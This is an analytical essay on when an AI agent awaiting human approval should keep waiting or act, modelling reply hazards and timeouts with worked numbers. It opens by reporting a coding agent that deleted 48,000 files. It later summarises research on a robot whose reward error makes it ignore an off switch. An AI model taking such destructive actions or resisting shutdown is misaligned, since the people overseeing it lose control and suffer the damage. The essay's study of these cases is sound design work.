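The size of a loss is often harder to estimate than its probability. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a deleted record, a sent message or a completed payment can have consequences that persist whatever the agent does next. The agent may also be wrong about what its action will affect. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK gives the cause in its title, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a command that seems to delete something small can reach files elsewhere.

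Suppose there is also a one-in-10,000 chance that the database column holds records the company must keep by law, and that losing them would cost 1,000,000. This adds 100 to the expected loss, twice as much as the risk of breaking a program. The value of running the change without a reply falls from 45 to about −55. If the chance is only one in 100,000, it adds 10 to the expected loss, and running the change is still worth 35.

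The agent can't use experience to tell these two cases apart. Even if such a loss occurs once in 10,000 changes, a history of 200 changes would contain none 98% of the time, and the agent would need about 30,000 changes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The critical reply rate differs little between the cases, at 0.0105 in the first and 0.0167 in the second. But whether the agent drops the change or runs it when the timeout expires does depend on the case, so most of the harm from misjudging a rare loss comes from choosing the wrong fallback.

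Leaving a loss out of the agent's model is worse than estimating it badly. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated robots that infer a human's preferences from a series of orders and may disobey an order that seems mistaken. Robots whose model lacked something the human cared about obeyed too little, and some would have done better by always obeying. When the model instead included irrelevant considerations, the robots obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than if they had always obeyed. By analogy, an agent with a pending request should include doubtful sources of harm in L, even though this will cause some unnecessary waiting.

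Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and counts how often it would have obeyed the first order it received if it had followed its own model. If that is well below 100% of the time, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. An agent that requests approvals could similarly compare its estimates of q with how often engineers refuse, although this would reveal little about losses too rare to have occurred yet.

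No such check helps if the agent's values are wrong in a way that makes it ignore the answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it treat a loss of 50 as a large gain. The error does harm in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since the human can never receive more than 2, the expected value is negative. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the expected value rises to 0.9, provided the robot can't find a way around the switch. Developers can likewise hard-code an agent to require approval before certain actions, whatever its own estimate of qL.

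## Why do constant and rising reply rates lead to waiting forever or not at all?

Suppose the engineer's reply hazard has the same value λ at every moment. The time to a reply, T, then follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ. Statisticians call this distribution memoryless. For an agent that has already waited s minutes, the probability of waiting more than t minutes longer is

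Pr(T > s + t | T > s) = e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt),

which doesn't contain s. At a rate of 0.1 per minute, the expected further wait is 10 minutes when the agent sends its request, and it is still 10 minutes after half an hour of silence. The reply isn't overdue, and it hasn't become less likely either.

Since the payoffs don't change with silence either, the agent faces the same choice at minute 30 as at minute zero. If waiting was better at the start, it remains better for as long as the silence lasts. If acting was better, the agent should not have waited at all.

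The algebra is short. With a constant hazard and no discounting, the formula for the value of a timeout becomes

J(τ) = V_0 + (G − c/λ)(1 − e^(−λτ)).

The first bracket is the gain from a reply minus the expected delay cost of waiting until it comes. The second is the probability that the reply comes before the timeout. Only the second bracket depends on τ, and it increases as τ increases. The agent should therefore wait forever if the first bracket is positive and not wait at all if it is negative.

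| Average reply time (minutes) | Rate λ (per minute) | Act at once | 30-minute timeout | Wait without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 45 | 83 | 85 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 45 | 62 | 70 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 45 | 32 | −5 |

When replies take 10 minutes on average, the 30-minute timeout is only 2 worse than waiting without limit. When they take 100 minutes, it limits the loss to 13 instead of 50. The timeout is never the best plan in the table, but it always avoids a very large loss, which matters to an agent that doesn't know the average reply time (the section on silence works through this case).

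In the third row, λ equals the critical reply rate h* of 0.02, and every timeout is worth exactly 45. Waiting without limit is worth 47.4 if the engineer replies at a rate of 0.021 per minute, and 42.4 at 0.019. The best timeout jumps from zero to infinity as λ rises past h*, while the value of the plan barely changes. An agent whose estimate of the rate is slightly off may choose the wrong extreme, but it loses little when the rate is near the threshold.

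With discounting, the formula is

J(τ) = V_0 + [(λG − r·V_0 − c) / (λ + r)] · (1 − e^(−(λ+r)τ)).

The timeout again only scales a fixed amount, whose sign depends on whether λ is above h*. At a discount rate of 1% per minute, waiting without limit for the engineer who replies in 10 minutes on average is worth 77.3. If the average is 40 minutes, waiting is worth 55 without discounting, so the agent should wait, but 39.3 with discounting, so the agent should run the change at once.

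### What waiting forever involves

An agent that waits forever sets no timeout, but its actual waits can still be short. At a constant reply rate of 0.1 per minute, the agent gets half its replies within 7 minutes and 95% within 30. About one request in 400 takes more than an hour.

In about one case in 150, the reply takes more than 50 minutes and the agent ends up worse off than if it had run the change immediately. But giving up at minute 50 wouldn't recover the loss, and from that point on waiting is worth 85 and running the change 45, just as at the start. The 30-minute timeout is worse than waiting for the same reason. It takes effect in 5% of cases and loses an expected 40 each time, which accounts for the difference of 2 in the table.

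All of this depends on the reply rate staying at 0.1. At that rate, the chance of two hours of silence is about one in 160,000, so an agent that hears nothing for two hours should question its estimate of the rate before relying on the formula.

### An early result about software assistants

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe reach the same conclusion for software that hands a decision to a person. If the person's probability of responding stays constant and the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate, the software should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. They add that this can hold even when the total cost could become very high, because the expected further cost at each moment is low.

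They derive this from their condition, described earlier, for planning to take a decision back, which they write as

∫ₜ P(t′) W(t′) dt′ − W(t) > EQ_U(t) − EQ_A(t).

W(t) is the total cost of having waited until t, and the right-hand side is the user's decision quality minus the agent's. The integral runs from t to the deadline. The problem is P, which the paper defines as the unconditional density of response times. Integrating P from zero to some time gives the probability, at the moment of asking, of a response by then. An agent that has waited until t without a response needs the density conditional on having received none so far, which means dividing the integral by S(t).

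For a rate of 0.1, a steady delay cost of 1 and a distant deadline, the left-hand side as printed is 10 at the start and about −28 after half an hour, but the expected cost of further waiting can't be negative. After division by S(t), the left-hand side is 10 at every moment, and the conclusion relies on its being constant. The conclusion is therefore right, although the printed inequality doesn't yield the reason given for it.

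It also assumes that the user had control "originally", which has to mean that handing over control was the right choice. If replies take 100 minutes on average, the corrected left-hand side is always 100, while the quality difference is only 50. An agent that asked this engineer by mistake and then noticed should take the decision back immediately, however long it has already waited.

The same person can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the device. Scerri and colleagues estimated that their users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on a workstation and an hour to answer a message on a handheld device. With the payoffs from the database change, waiting without limit would be worth 90 for the dialog box and 35 for the handheld, so the agent should wait when the user is at a desk and act at once when the user is away from it.

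### Callers on hold

Mandelbaum and Shimkin had already proved an all-or-nothing result for telephone queues. Their callers wait in order of arrival for one of several operators and differ in how much they mind a minute on hold relative to how much they value the service. Whatever the other callers do, the hazard that a caller faces never falls, so each caller should either hang up immediately if every operator is busy or stay until served. The model has exactly one equilibrium, a state in which callers' expectations match the waits that their own choices produce. In it, everyone whose critical rate is above a certain level hangs up at once and everyone else stays. Since nobody leaves partway, the hazard for those who stay is constant. It equals that level, so a caller whose critical rate is also at that level does equally well with any timeout. Mandelbaum and Shimkin were not satisfied with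 this as a description of real callers, who often hang up partway through a wait. They named three assumptions that might be wrong: that a caller minds every minute on hold equally, that the queue works normally, and that callers know the true distribution of waits.

### When the rate rises

A constant rate is the borderline case of a hazard that never falls as the silence continues. With a steady delay cost, such a hazard can cross h* only while rising. J is at its lowest at that crossing, so the best timeout is either zero or infinity.

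Suppose the engineer looks through all pending requests at some point in the next hour, and any moment in that hour is equally likely. The reply time is then uniform over 60 minutes, and the hazard is

h(t) = 1/(60 − t).

It starts at 1/60, or 0.0167 per minute, and rises because the same probability of a reply has to fit into less and less remaining time. For the database change,

J(τ) = 45 − τ/6 + τ²/120.

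| Timeout τ (minutes) | Hazard at τ (per minute) | J(τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0167 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 0.0200 | 44.2 |
| 20 | 0.0250 | 45.0 |
| 30 | 0.0333 | 47.5 |
| 40 | 0.0500 | 51.7 |
| 50 | 0.1000 | 57.5 |
| 60 | – | 65.0 |

The opening hazard is below h*. The first minute of waiting gains 0.0167 × 50 = 0.83 on average and loses 1, so an agent that looks only one minute ahead runs the change immediately and gets 45, although waiting for the reply would give it 95 − 30 = 65 on average. The worst timeout is minute 10, when the hazard reaches h*. An agent that stops then has waited through the minutes when the expected gain was less than 1, and gives up just as it rises above 1.

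A 30-minute timeout adds only 2.5 to the value of acting at once, while waiting the full hour adds 20. A developer who chooses a moderate timeout as a compromise would do nearly as badly here as one who didn't wait at all.

The one-minute test gives the wrong answer when the window is between 50 and 100 minutes long, because an agent that follows it acts at once when it should wait. If the engineer is sure to reply within 50 minutes, the opening hazard is already at h* and the test is right. The test is also right if the window is longer than 100 minutes, because the average wait then exceeds 50 minutes and acting at once is best.

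People may well use this test anyway. In *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, Shimkin and Mandelbaum call callers myopic if they hang up as soon as waiting a little longer stops being worthwhile. They give two reasons to expect this. Callers probably decide as they go, and those who usually hang up early know little about long waits, so they extrapolate from short ones. An agent that has always used a short timeout would also have to extrapolate, since its records contain no long waits.

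A queue produces a rising reply rate even if the person works at a steady pace. Suppose the engineer answers requests in order, completing them at a constant rate that averages 10 minutes each, and the agent is second in line. The hazard of a reply to the agent starts at zero, because the engineer must finish the first request first, and then rises towards 0.1. An agent looking one minute ahead sees no chance of a reply and runs the change. But the average wait is only 20 minutes, so waiting is worth 75. The agent should wait if it is in the first four places and act at once if it is sixth or later. In fifth place, the two options are equally good.

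In all these examples, the agent can decide without knowing the shape of the distribution. If the hazard never falls and there is no discounting, the best plan is either to wait forever or not to wait at all, and the agent can choose between them by comparing the average reply time with G/c, as before. An average is much easier to estimate than a hazard curve. With discounting, the agent would also need to know how reply times vary around the average.

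### More than one person to ask

Broder and Mitzenmacher, in *Optimal Plans for Aggregation*, study a program that has sent the same query to several servers, such as a search engine with its index spread over many machines, and must decide when to return what it has. More responses make the result more valuable, but the longer the program waits, the more that value is discounted. When only one response is outstanding, the program faces the same decision as an agent with one pending request. They prove that if the server's response rate never falls and the discount rate never rises, the program should either return at once or wait until that response arrives. Statisticians had studied similar problems, with a fixed penalty per unit of time, since the 1970s.

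If all the servers respond at the same constant rate and the discount rate is also constant, the best plan is to wait for a certain number of responses and return as soon as the program has them, regardless of how long that takes. The proof relies on a constant rate being both weakly rising and weakly falling. For suitable rising rates, the program should return immediately or wait for the next response. For suitable falling rates, it should wait up to some fixed time. Both results apply to a constant rate, and they can both hold only if the time already spent waiting makes no difference.

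The reply rates of independent sources add up. Suppose an agent could ask one or both of two engineers, each of whom replies at a constant rate of 0.015 per minute, and one answer is enough. If it asks one engineer, the average wait is 67 minutes and waiting is worth 28, so the agent should run the change without an answer. If it asks both, the combined rate is 0.03, the average wait is 33 minutes, and waiting is worth 62, so it should wait with no time limit. Asking both also takes up more human time, and the rates stop adding up if each engineer leaves the request to the other.

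### How far the result reaches

Without discounting, the all-or-nothing rule doesn't even require a hazard that never falls. It's enough that the mean residual wait m(t) is finite and never grows. Take any timeout τ:

- If m(τ) is below G/c, continuing to wait is better than stopping at τ, so waiting without limit beats that timeout.
- If m(τ) is G/c or more, m was at least as large at every earlier moment. Since m never grows, h = (m′ + 1)/m is at most 1/m, and so at most h*. No minute before τ was worth more than it cost, so acting at once is at least as good as that timeout.

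Suppose the engineer's reply is equally likely at any moment of the next hour except for minutes 10 to 20, when the engineer is on a call. The hazard rises for ten minutes, drops to zero, and then jumps back up. J climbs to 46 at minute 10, falls to 38 at minute 20, and ends at 62. The drop in the hazard creates a small peak at minute 10, but waiting without limit gives a higher J because the expected remaining wait has shrunk from 33 minutes at the start to 30 at minute 10.

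This extension fails under discounting. Broder and Mitzenmacher construct an example in which a response is equally likely to arrive at any moment between times 0 and 2 or between times 4 and 12. One response is worth 1 and two are worth 10, and the value falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, per unit of time. If the first response arrives between times 0.5 and 2, the program should wait for the second until time 2 and then give up. The mean residual wait shrinks throughout, but waiting from time 2 to time 4 would reduce the value of any later response by a factor of more than seven. An agent whose payoff loses value that fast should therefore not rely on the mean residual wait. If the hazard never falls, the all-or-nothing result still holds, with or without a constant discount rate.

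### When delay gets more expensive

The result is less robust to a change in the delay cost. Suppose replies come at a constant 0.1 per minute, but the delay cost is e^(0.05t) instead of a steady 1. It then doubles about every 14 minutes and reaches 20 per minute after an hour. The chance of a reply brings 0.1 × 50 = 5 per minute throughout, so waiting is worthwhile until the delay cost reaches 5:

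e^(0.05τ) = 5, or τ = ln 5 / 0.05 ≈ 32 minutes.

The agent now has a finite best timeout, although nothing about the engineer has changed. The plan is worth 77, compared with 75 for waiting without limit. The improvement is small because 96% of replies arrive before minute 32. How much the timeout matters depends on how fast the cost grows.

| Growth of delay cost (per minute) | Best timeout (minutes) | J at the best timeout | J without limit |
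|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 1% | 161 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 32 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| 10% | 16 | 68.9 | −∞ |
| 15% | 11 | 63.7 | −∞ |

At 1% growth, the timeout is so late that the agent almost never reaches it. At 10% growth, which matches the reply rate, each additional minute costs about 10% more than the last and is about 10% less likely to be needed. The two effects cancel, so every minute adds the same amount to the expected cost, and an unlimited wait has an infinite expected cost. The agent then needs the timeout, even though the reply will usually arrive first.

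Slower growth in the delay cost matters even less than the 5% case. Suppose one more colleague gets stuck every ten minutes and each adds 1 per minute, making the delay cost 1 + 0.1t. The best timeout is minute 40, when the delay cost reaches 5, but stopping then improves on waiting without limit by only 0.2. If the delay cost levels off below 5, no finite timeout is best, because waiting remains worthwhile at every minute.

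Shimkin and Mandelbaum's *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* imposes a condition of the same form to ensure that every caller eventually gives up. The cost of another minute, divided by the value of the service, must eventually exceed and stay above the rate at which all operators together finish calls. The hazard can never exceed that rate, so from then on the chance of being served is too small to justify waiting. Because both the cost and the hazard may rise in the model, waiting can stop being worthwhile and become worthwhile again later, so the first good moment to hang up may not be the best one.

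When identical callers share a queue, accelerating costs can also make them leave at random times. Haviv and Ritov (2001), in *Homogeneous customers renege from invisible queues at random times*, prove this for callers who know only how long they have waited. A lone agent has no reason to randomise, but these callers affect one another's waits. If they all planned to hang up at the same moment, one of them could do better by staying a little longer while the queue emptied. Agents that share one engineer and use the same timeout might face a similar problem if timed-out requests leave the engineer's queue.

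Scerri and colleagues needed accelerating costs for their meeting assistants. They combined constant response rates with a wait cost of W(t) = ω·e^(ωt). Setting the derivative of their value formula to zero gives the best time to take the decision back,

T = (1/ω) · ln(ρ(β − α)/ω²),

where ρ is the user's response rate and β − α is the difference in quality between the user's decision and the agent's. This is the moment at which the cost of another instant of waiting, ω²e^(ωT), equals the expected gain from a response, ρ(β − α). For a small meeting with the user in the office, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* gives a value of 14.8 if the agent decides alone, 41.9 if it asks and takes the decision back at the best time, and −277 if it waits indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking with a time limit is worth no more than deciding alone,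 at 14.6, and waiting indefinitely comes out at about −2 × 10¹⁷. That number says more about exponential functions than about meetings, but the ranking of the plans doesn't depend on its size.

They also simulated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, all with constant response rates. The best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable one and leave it there if the wait cost grew slowly, or to take it back after a brief chance to respond if the wait cost grew quickly.

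The missing division by S(t) in their inequality becomes a real error here. With a delay cost of e^(0.05t) and a distant deadline, the printed left-hand side starts at 20 and only falls, so it never exceeds the quality difference of 50. An agent using it would conclude that it should never take the decision back. The corrected left-hand side is 20·e^(0.05t), which passes 50 after about 18 minutes. From then on, stopping is better than waiting without limit, so the agent needs a timeout. The inequality doesn't give the best time to stop. A limited further wait is still worthwhile at minute 18, and the best time is minute 32.

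A deadline can make the optimal timeout finite even when the loss per minute of waiting is constant. Suppose replies again come at 0.1 per minute and each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by 1, but any request still undecided at minute 30 causes a one-off loss K, perhaps because a maintenance window closes. Just before the deadline, continuing to wait is worth 95 − 10 − K and running the change is worth 45. If K is more than 40, the agent should therefore stop waiting and run the change just before minute 30. If K is smaller, it should keep waiting past the deadline without limit.

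## When does a falling reply rate justify a finite timeout?

When the delay cost is steady, a finite timeout has to come from a drop in the reply rate. Suppose the hazard only ever falls as the silence continues. It can then cross the critical reply rate h* at most once, which leaves three cases:

- The hazard starts at or below h*. No minute of waiting is worth its cost, so the agent should act at once.
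- The hazard stays above h* forever. Every further minute is worth its cost, so the agent should wait without limit.
- The hazard starts above h* and later drops below it. The agent should wait until the crossing and then stop.

An agent that looks only one minute ahead makes the right choice in all three cases. By the same rule, an agent that crashes while waiting and restarts after the crossing should use its fallback immediately.

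It's easy to overlook the second case. Suppose the engineer's reply hazard is

h(t) = 0.025 + 0.175·e^(−t/10).

The reply rate starts at 0.2 per minute and falls by seven eighths, mostly in the first half hour, but stays above 0.02, the critical rate for the database change. The expected further wait grows from 11 minutes at the start towards 40 minutes, and never reaches the 50 minutes at which stopping would be better. Waiting without limit is worth 83.7 at the start. However long the silence has lasted, continuing to wait is worth at least 55, compared with 45 for running the change.

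If the floor is 0.015 instead and the hazard still starts at 0.2, the hazard falls below 0.02 after 36 minutes. A timeout at that point is worth 81.3, and waiting without limit is worth 80.0. The best timeout changes from infinity to 36 minutes, but an agent that misjudged the floor would lose little.

### Two formulas for the timeout

The Lomax distribution is a convenient model of a hazard that falls all the way to zero:

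S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α  and  h(t) = α / (β + t).

The shape α and the scale β are both positive. After a long silence, the hazard is roughly α/t, so it halves whenever the silence doubles. Setting it equal to c/G gives

τ* = αG/c − β,

or zero if this is negative.

With α = 1.5 and β = 10, the hazard starts at 0.15 per minute and the average reply takes 20 minutes. The timeout is 1.5 × 50 − 10 = 65 minutes, and the plan is worth 79.9, compared with 75 for waiting without limit and 45 for running the change at once.

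After t minutes of silence, the expected further wait for this engineer is 20 + 2t minutes, which passes 50 minutes at minute 15. From then on, running the change is better than waiting indefinitely. But the hazard at minute 15 is still 0.06, three times the critical rate, so the agent should wait another 50 minutes before it gives up.

The next table keeps β = 10 and varies α.

| α | Opening hazard (per minute) | Average reply time (minutes) | Best timeout (minutes) | J at the best timeout | J without limit |
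|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | infinite | 0 | 45.0 | −∞ |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | infinite | 15 | 51.8 | −∞ |
| 1 | 0.10 | infinite | 40 | 68.9 | −∞ |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 20 | 65 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 10 | 90 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 5 | 140 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The timeout matters most when α is low, which is also when it is shortest. An engineer with α = 3 has nearly always answered long before minute 140, so a limit makes almost no difference. With α at 1 or below, very long waits are so common that the average wait is infinite, and an agent without a limit has an unbounded expected loss.

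Having a timeout matters much more than its exact length. With α = 1.5, every timeout between 40 and 100 minutes is within 0.4 of the best, and a 30-minute timeout is only 1.1 worse than the best.

Pandey and colleagues found a similarly flat curve for Microsoft's unresponsive servers, where the choice is between waiting for a server to recover by itself and rebooting it. They suggest using the leeway to penalise very long waits. They also derive the Lomax timeout, but their printed formula divides by the shape parameter when, according to their own hazard function, it should multiply by it. With the misprinted formula, the engineer with α = 1.5 would set a timeout of 23 minutes instead of 65 and lose about 2 minutes.

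Microsoft used to reboot any server that had not responded for ten minutes, a limit that Pandey and colleagues attributed to "historical reasons". Fitting a limit to each group of servers, usually a shorter one, reduced customers' downtime by 3%. Fitting limits for servers that were already restarting reduced it by 4–5%.

The Weibull distribution, another standard model of waiting times, has

S(t) = exp(−(t/θ)^k)  and  h(t) = (k/θ)(t/θ)^(k−1).

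For a shape k below 1, the hazard falls, and it crosses the critical rate at

τ* = θ·(k / (θh*))^(1/(1−k)).

With k = 0.5 and θ = 10, the average reply again takes 20 minutes, and the timeout is 10 × 2.5² = 62.5 minutes. The plan is worth 76.6, only 1.6 more than waiting without limit.

A Weibull hazard with k below 1 starts infinitely high and falls to zero, so the best timeout is always finite and never zero. It can still be very short: with θ = 1,000, the average reply takes more than a day, but the best timeout is 38 seconds. That is just long enough to get a reply from an engineer who is already looking at the screen. Waiting that long is worth about 0.6 more than running the change at once.

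At the other extreme, k = 0.9 and θ = 10 give a timeout of about 65 years. The hazard then falls so slowly that the engineer's reply time is nearly memoryless, and a timeout makes practically no difference.

As a reply becomes more valuable or delay less harmful, the Lomax timeout grows linearly with G/c, while the Weibull timeout grows as G/c raised to the power 1/(1−k), which is the square of G/c when k = 0.5.

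| G/c (minutes) | Lomax timeout (minutes) | Requests still open then | Weibull timeout (minutes) | Requests still open then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.5 | 13.8% | 15.6 | 28.7% |
| 50 | 65 | 4.9% | 62.5 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 140 | 1.7% | 250 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 740 | 0.15% | 6,250 | practically none |

In the last row, the agent should give up after about 12 hours under the Lomax model and after more than four days under the Weibull model, although both engineers take 20 minutes on average. The Weibull engineer will almost certainly reply before the limit, while about one request in 650 reaches it under the Lomax model.

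With discounting, h* replaces c/G in the Lomax formula, which becomes τ* = α/h* − β. A discount rate of 1% per minute raises h* to 0.029. This shortens the Lomax timeout from 65 to 42 minutes and the Weibull timeout from 62.5 to 30.

### What a heavy tail adds

Both of these distributions have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very long waits are more common than under any exponential distribution. A heavy tail guarantees that the best timeout is finite, but not that it is positive.

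The proof is short. Suppose the mean residual wait never rose above some limit M. At any moment, the chance of waiting more than another 2M minutes would then be at most one half, since otherwise the average would be above M. At least half of all open requests would therefore get a reply within the next 2M minutes:

S(t + 2M) ≤ S(t)/2.

If the mean residual wait never exceeded M minutes, the share of open requests would halve at least every 2M minutes, and so fall at least as fast as some exponential distribution. A heavy tail rules this out, so the mean residual wait must at some point exceed any limit, including G/c. At that point, stopping is better than waiting for as long as it takes, so a plan with a timeout there beats a plan with none. A similar argument gives the same result with discounting, as long as r·V_0 + c is above zero.

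The proof does not establish that the agent should wait at all. If the engineer's reply time follows a Lomax distribution with α = 1.5 and β = 100, the hazard starts at 0.015 and only falls, so the agent should run the change immediately, even though the tail is as heavy as before.

A finite timeout doesn't require a heavy tail either. The hazard that levelled off at 0.015 has an exponential tail, and its mean residual wait never exceeds 67 minutes, but the agent still needed a limit because 67 is more than 50. Whether a finite timeout is justified depends on how the hazard compares with h*, and the tail determines that only for very long silences.

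### When replies take time to start

People need time to read a request before they can answer it, so the reply rate may rise for a while before it falls. Neither the Lomax nor the Weibull distribution can describe this, but the log-logistic distribution can:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/θ)^k).

The scale θ is the median reply time. If k is above 1, the hazard starts at zero, climbs to a peak and then falls back towards zero. With k = 2 and θ = 10, it is

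h(t) = 2t / (100 + t²),

which peaks at 0.1 per minute after ten minutes. Setting it equal to 0.02 gives t² − 100t + 100 = 0, which has solutions at about 1 and 99 minutes.

J falls to a low of 44.5 at minute 1, slightly worse than not waiting, and peaks at 79.8 at minute 99. Waiting without limit is worth 79.3, so the timeout adds only 0.5, even though this distribution has a heavy tail. An agent that solved the equation and used the first solution, minute 1, would get 35 less than the maximum.

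A slower engineer makes acting at once a serious candidate too.

| Median reply time θ (minutes) | Hazard crosses h* (minutes) | J, acting at once | J at first crossing | J at second crossing | J without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 99 | 45 | 44.5 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| 30 | 10 and 90 | 45 | 40.3 | 52.5 | 47.9 |
| 40 | 20 and 80 | 45 | 36.5 | 40.7 | 32.2 |

At a median of 30 minutes, the agent should wait up to 90 minutes. At a median of 40 minutes, the second crossing is still a local maximum, but the agent would lose more in the first 20 minutes than it could expect to gain in the next 60, so it should run the change immediately.

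Pandey and colleagues used the log-logistic distribution for this flexibility. Their example is a type of hardware that usually recovers five to ten minutes after it stops responding. A model whose hazard can only fall would make zero the most likely recovery time.

A hump can also appear when the engineer's own reply rate never falls. *The Virtues of Hesitation* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2015) derives one by combining a rising rate with some chance that the event never happens. Suppose the engineer who will look through all requests at some point in the next hour has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking this one. The hazard rises from 0.015 to 0.15 over the hour and then drops to zero. The agent should wait the full 60 minutes and then stop, for an expected value of 57.

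### Requests sent in the evening

A reply rate that falls in the evening usually recovers the next morning. Suppose the agent sends its request at 18:00. Until 19:00, the engineer still checks messages occasionally and replies at a rate of 0.03 per minute. No reply can come between 19:00 and 09:00, after which the rate is 0.05 per minute.

If each minute of delay lowers the plan's value by 1, day and night, the 14 hours of the night lower it by 840, far more than a reply could add. The agent should wait until 19:00 and then run the change, which is worth 58.9 as a plan.

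But a delay at night may hurt nobody. If the delay cost drops to 0.02 per minute until the morning, it comes to 16.8 overnight, and the average wait after 09:00 adds another 20. The total of 36.8 is less than the gain of 50, so the agent should keep waiting at 19:00, which raises the value of the plan to 61.1. Waiting through the night is worthwhile as long as the overnight delay cost is below about 2.1 per hour.

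When an agent sends the same request at 19:00, the reply hazard is zero. If it looked only one minute ahead, it would run the change and get 45, although waiting until morning is worth 58.2.

Khan and Stinchcombe analyse hazards that fall and then rise again, which engineers call bathtub-shaped. With such a hazard, the searcher has to compare stopping at the downward crossing with never stopping. For the evening request, the choice is between stopping at 19:00 and waiting indefinitely.

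If the same rates and costs repeat every day, the agent faces the same choice each night, so if it was right to wait through one night, it is right to wait through the next. If the engineer also becomes less likely each day to return to an old request, the agent should eventually give up, at the end of a working day. A fixed 12-hour timeout does badly on this request because it expires at 06:00, when the agent has already waited through most of the night and the engineer is about to start work.

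### People who can stop waiting

*Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (McGuire and Kable, 2011) tested whether people adjust to the difference between a rising and a falling hazard. The 40 participants, recruited in a New Jersey shopping mall, each had ten minutes to earn money. In each trial, a light came on, and when it went out after a random delay, the participant earned 15 cents. At any time before then, the participant could take 1 cent instead and start a new trial after a two-second pause.

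For half of the participants, every delay between 0 and 12 seconds was equally likely. For the other half, the delays followed a heavy-tailed distribution cut off at 90 seconds. A quarter of these delays were shorter than 0.8 seconds, half were shorter than 3.6 seconds, and a quarter were longer than 15.9 seconds. Nobody told the participants how the delays were distributed.

For someone who always quits after t seconds, the expected earnings in cents per second are

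(15p + (1 − p)) / (w + 2),

where p is the chance that the reward comes before t and w is the average number of seconds spent waiting. The best policy in either group earns about $11.25 in ten minutes, or 1.9 cents per second. A second of waiting therefore costs 1.9 cents in lost earnings elsewhere, and a reward is worth 14 cents more than quitting. The critical rate is about 0.13 per second, or one reward every 7.5 seconds.

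With delays of up to 12 seconds, the best policy is never to quit. The hazard starts at 0.08, below the critical rate, but the average wait is only 6 seconds and the remaining wait keeps shrinking. With heavy-tailed delays, the hazard falls below the critical rate after about two seconds, and the best policy is to quit then.

| | Delays up to 12 seconds | Heavy-tailed delays |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | never quit | quit after about 2 seconds |
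| Median earnings | $10.69 | $7.29 |
| Median willingness to wait, out of 11 seconds | 9.73 | 3.34 |
| The same, for trials on which people waited at least 1 second | 10.74 | 7.38 |

People did adjust, and the groups began to diverge within about the first minute. But the average of 3.34 seconds in the heavy-tailed group makes their timing look better than it was, because it combines long waits with trials on which people took the 1 cent immediately, which is a poor policy in both groups. When people in that group did wait, they typically waited several seconds too long.

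People made the same error in later versions of the task. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* (2017), Lempert, McGuire and colleagues gave 60 people heavy-tailed delays for which the best time to quit was 2.22 seconds. Only five gave up sooner than that on average. A bar on the screen showed how long each wait had lasted, so the others had not simply lost track of time.

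In *When to quit*, a study of depression, Tsypes, McGuire and Dombrovski (2026) used reward delays of 1, 2, 3 or 20 seconds, each equally likely. A participant who had waited three seconds without a reward would therefore have to wait another 17. Even so, about 60% of the decisions to quit partway came after that point, and the 68 healthy participants overstayed by an average of 2.2 seconds per trial. Some of this is probably reaction time. All participants also had to learn the four delays by experience, and they quit sooner as the task went on.

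*Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* argues that a person with stable preferences and accurate expectations can choose to wait and then give up partway, even though this can look like a failure of self-control. By then, the person has learned that the reward didn't come early.

In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants also gave up sooner when they could earn more per second overall. This is the direction the formula for h* predicts when time is more valuable.

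These waits last seconds and involve a few cents, so the numbers don't carry over to approvals. But the direction of the error is relevant to a developer who sets a timeout by feel. When delays lasted up to 12 seconds, people could only err by quitting too soon. They could also err by waiting too long when delays were heavy-tailed, and those who had begun to wait mostly did.

### When the awaited event is bad news

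All of this assumes that the agent is waiting for something it wants. Khan and Stinchcombe ask more generally how long to hesitate before a costly action when some event may arrive at any moment. In each of their problems, delaying by a short time dt changes the expected payoff by

(a + b·h(t)) dt,

where a is a certain gain or loss from delay, and b is what the event adds or takes away if it arrives before the decision maker acts. A finite, positive delay can be optimal only if a and b have opposite signs.

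One of their examples is a firm that pays to search for a better supplier while a known one is available. Searching always costs money but succeeds only by chance, so a is negative and b is positive. The firm should stop when the hazard of success has fallen to r(c + π₀)/(π₁ − π₀), where π₀ and π₁ are the profits per unit of time from the known and the better supplier. With V_0 = π₀/r and V_R = π₁/r, this threshold equals the critical reply rate, (r·V_0 + c)/G.

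The costs and benefits of waiting are reversed for what they call inoculation, a costly precaution against a possible disaster. Delay brings a guaranteed saving but risks being too late, so a finite delay is optimal only if the hazard is rising.

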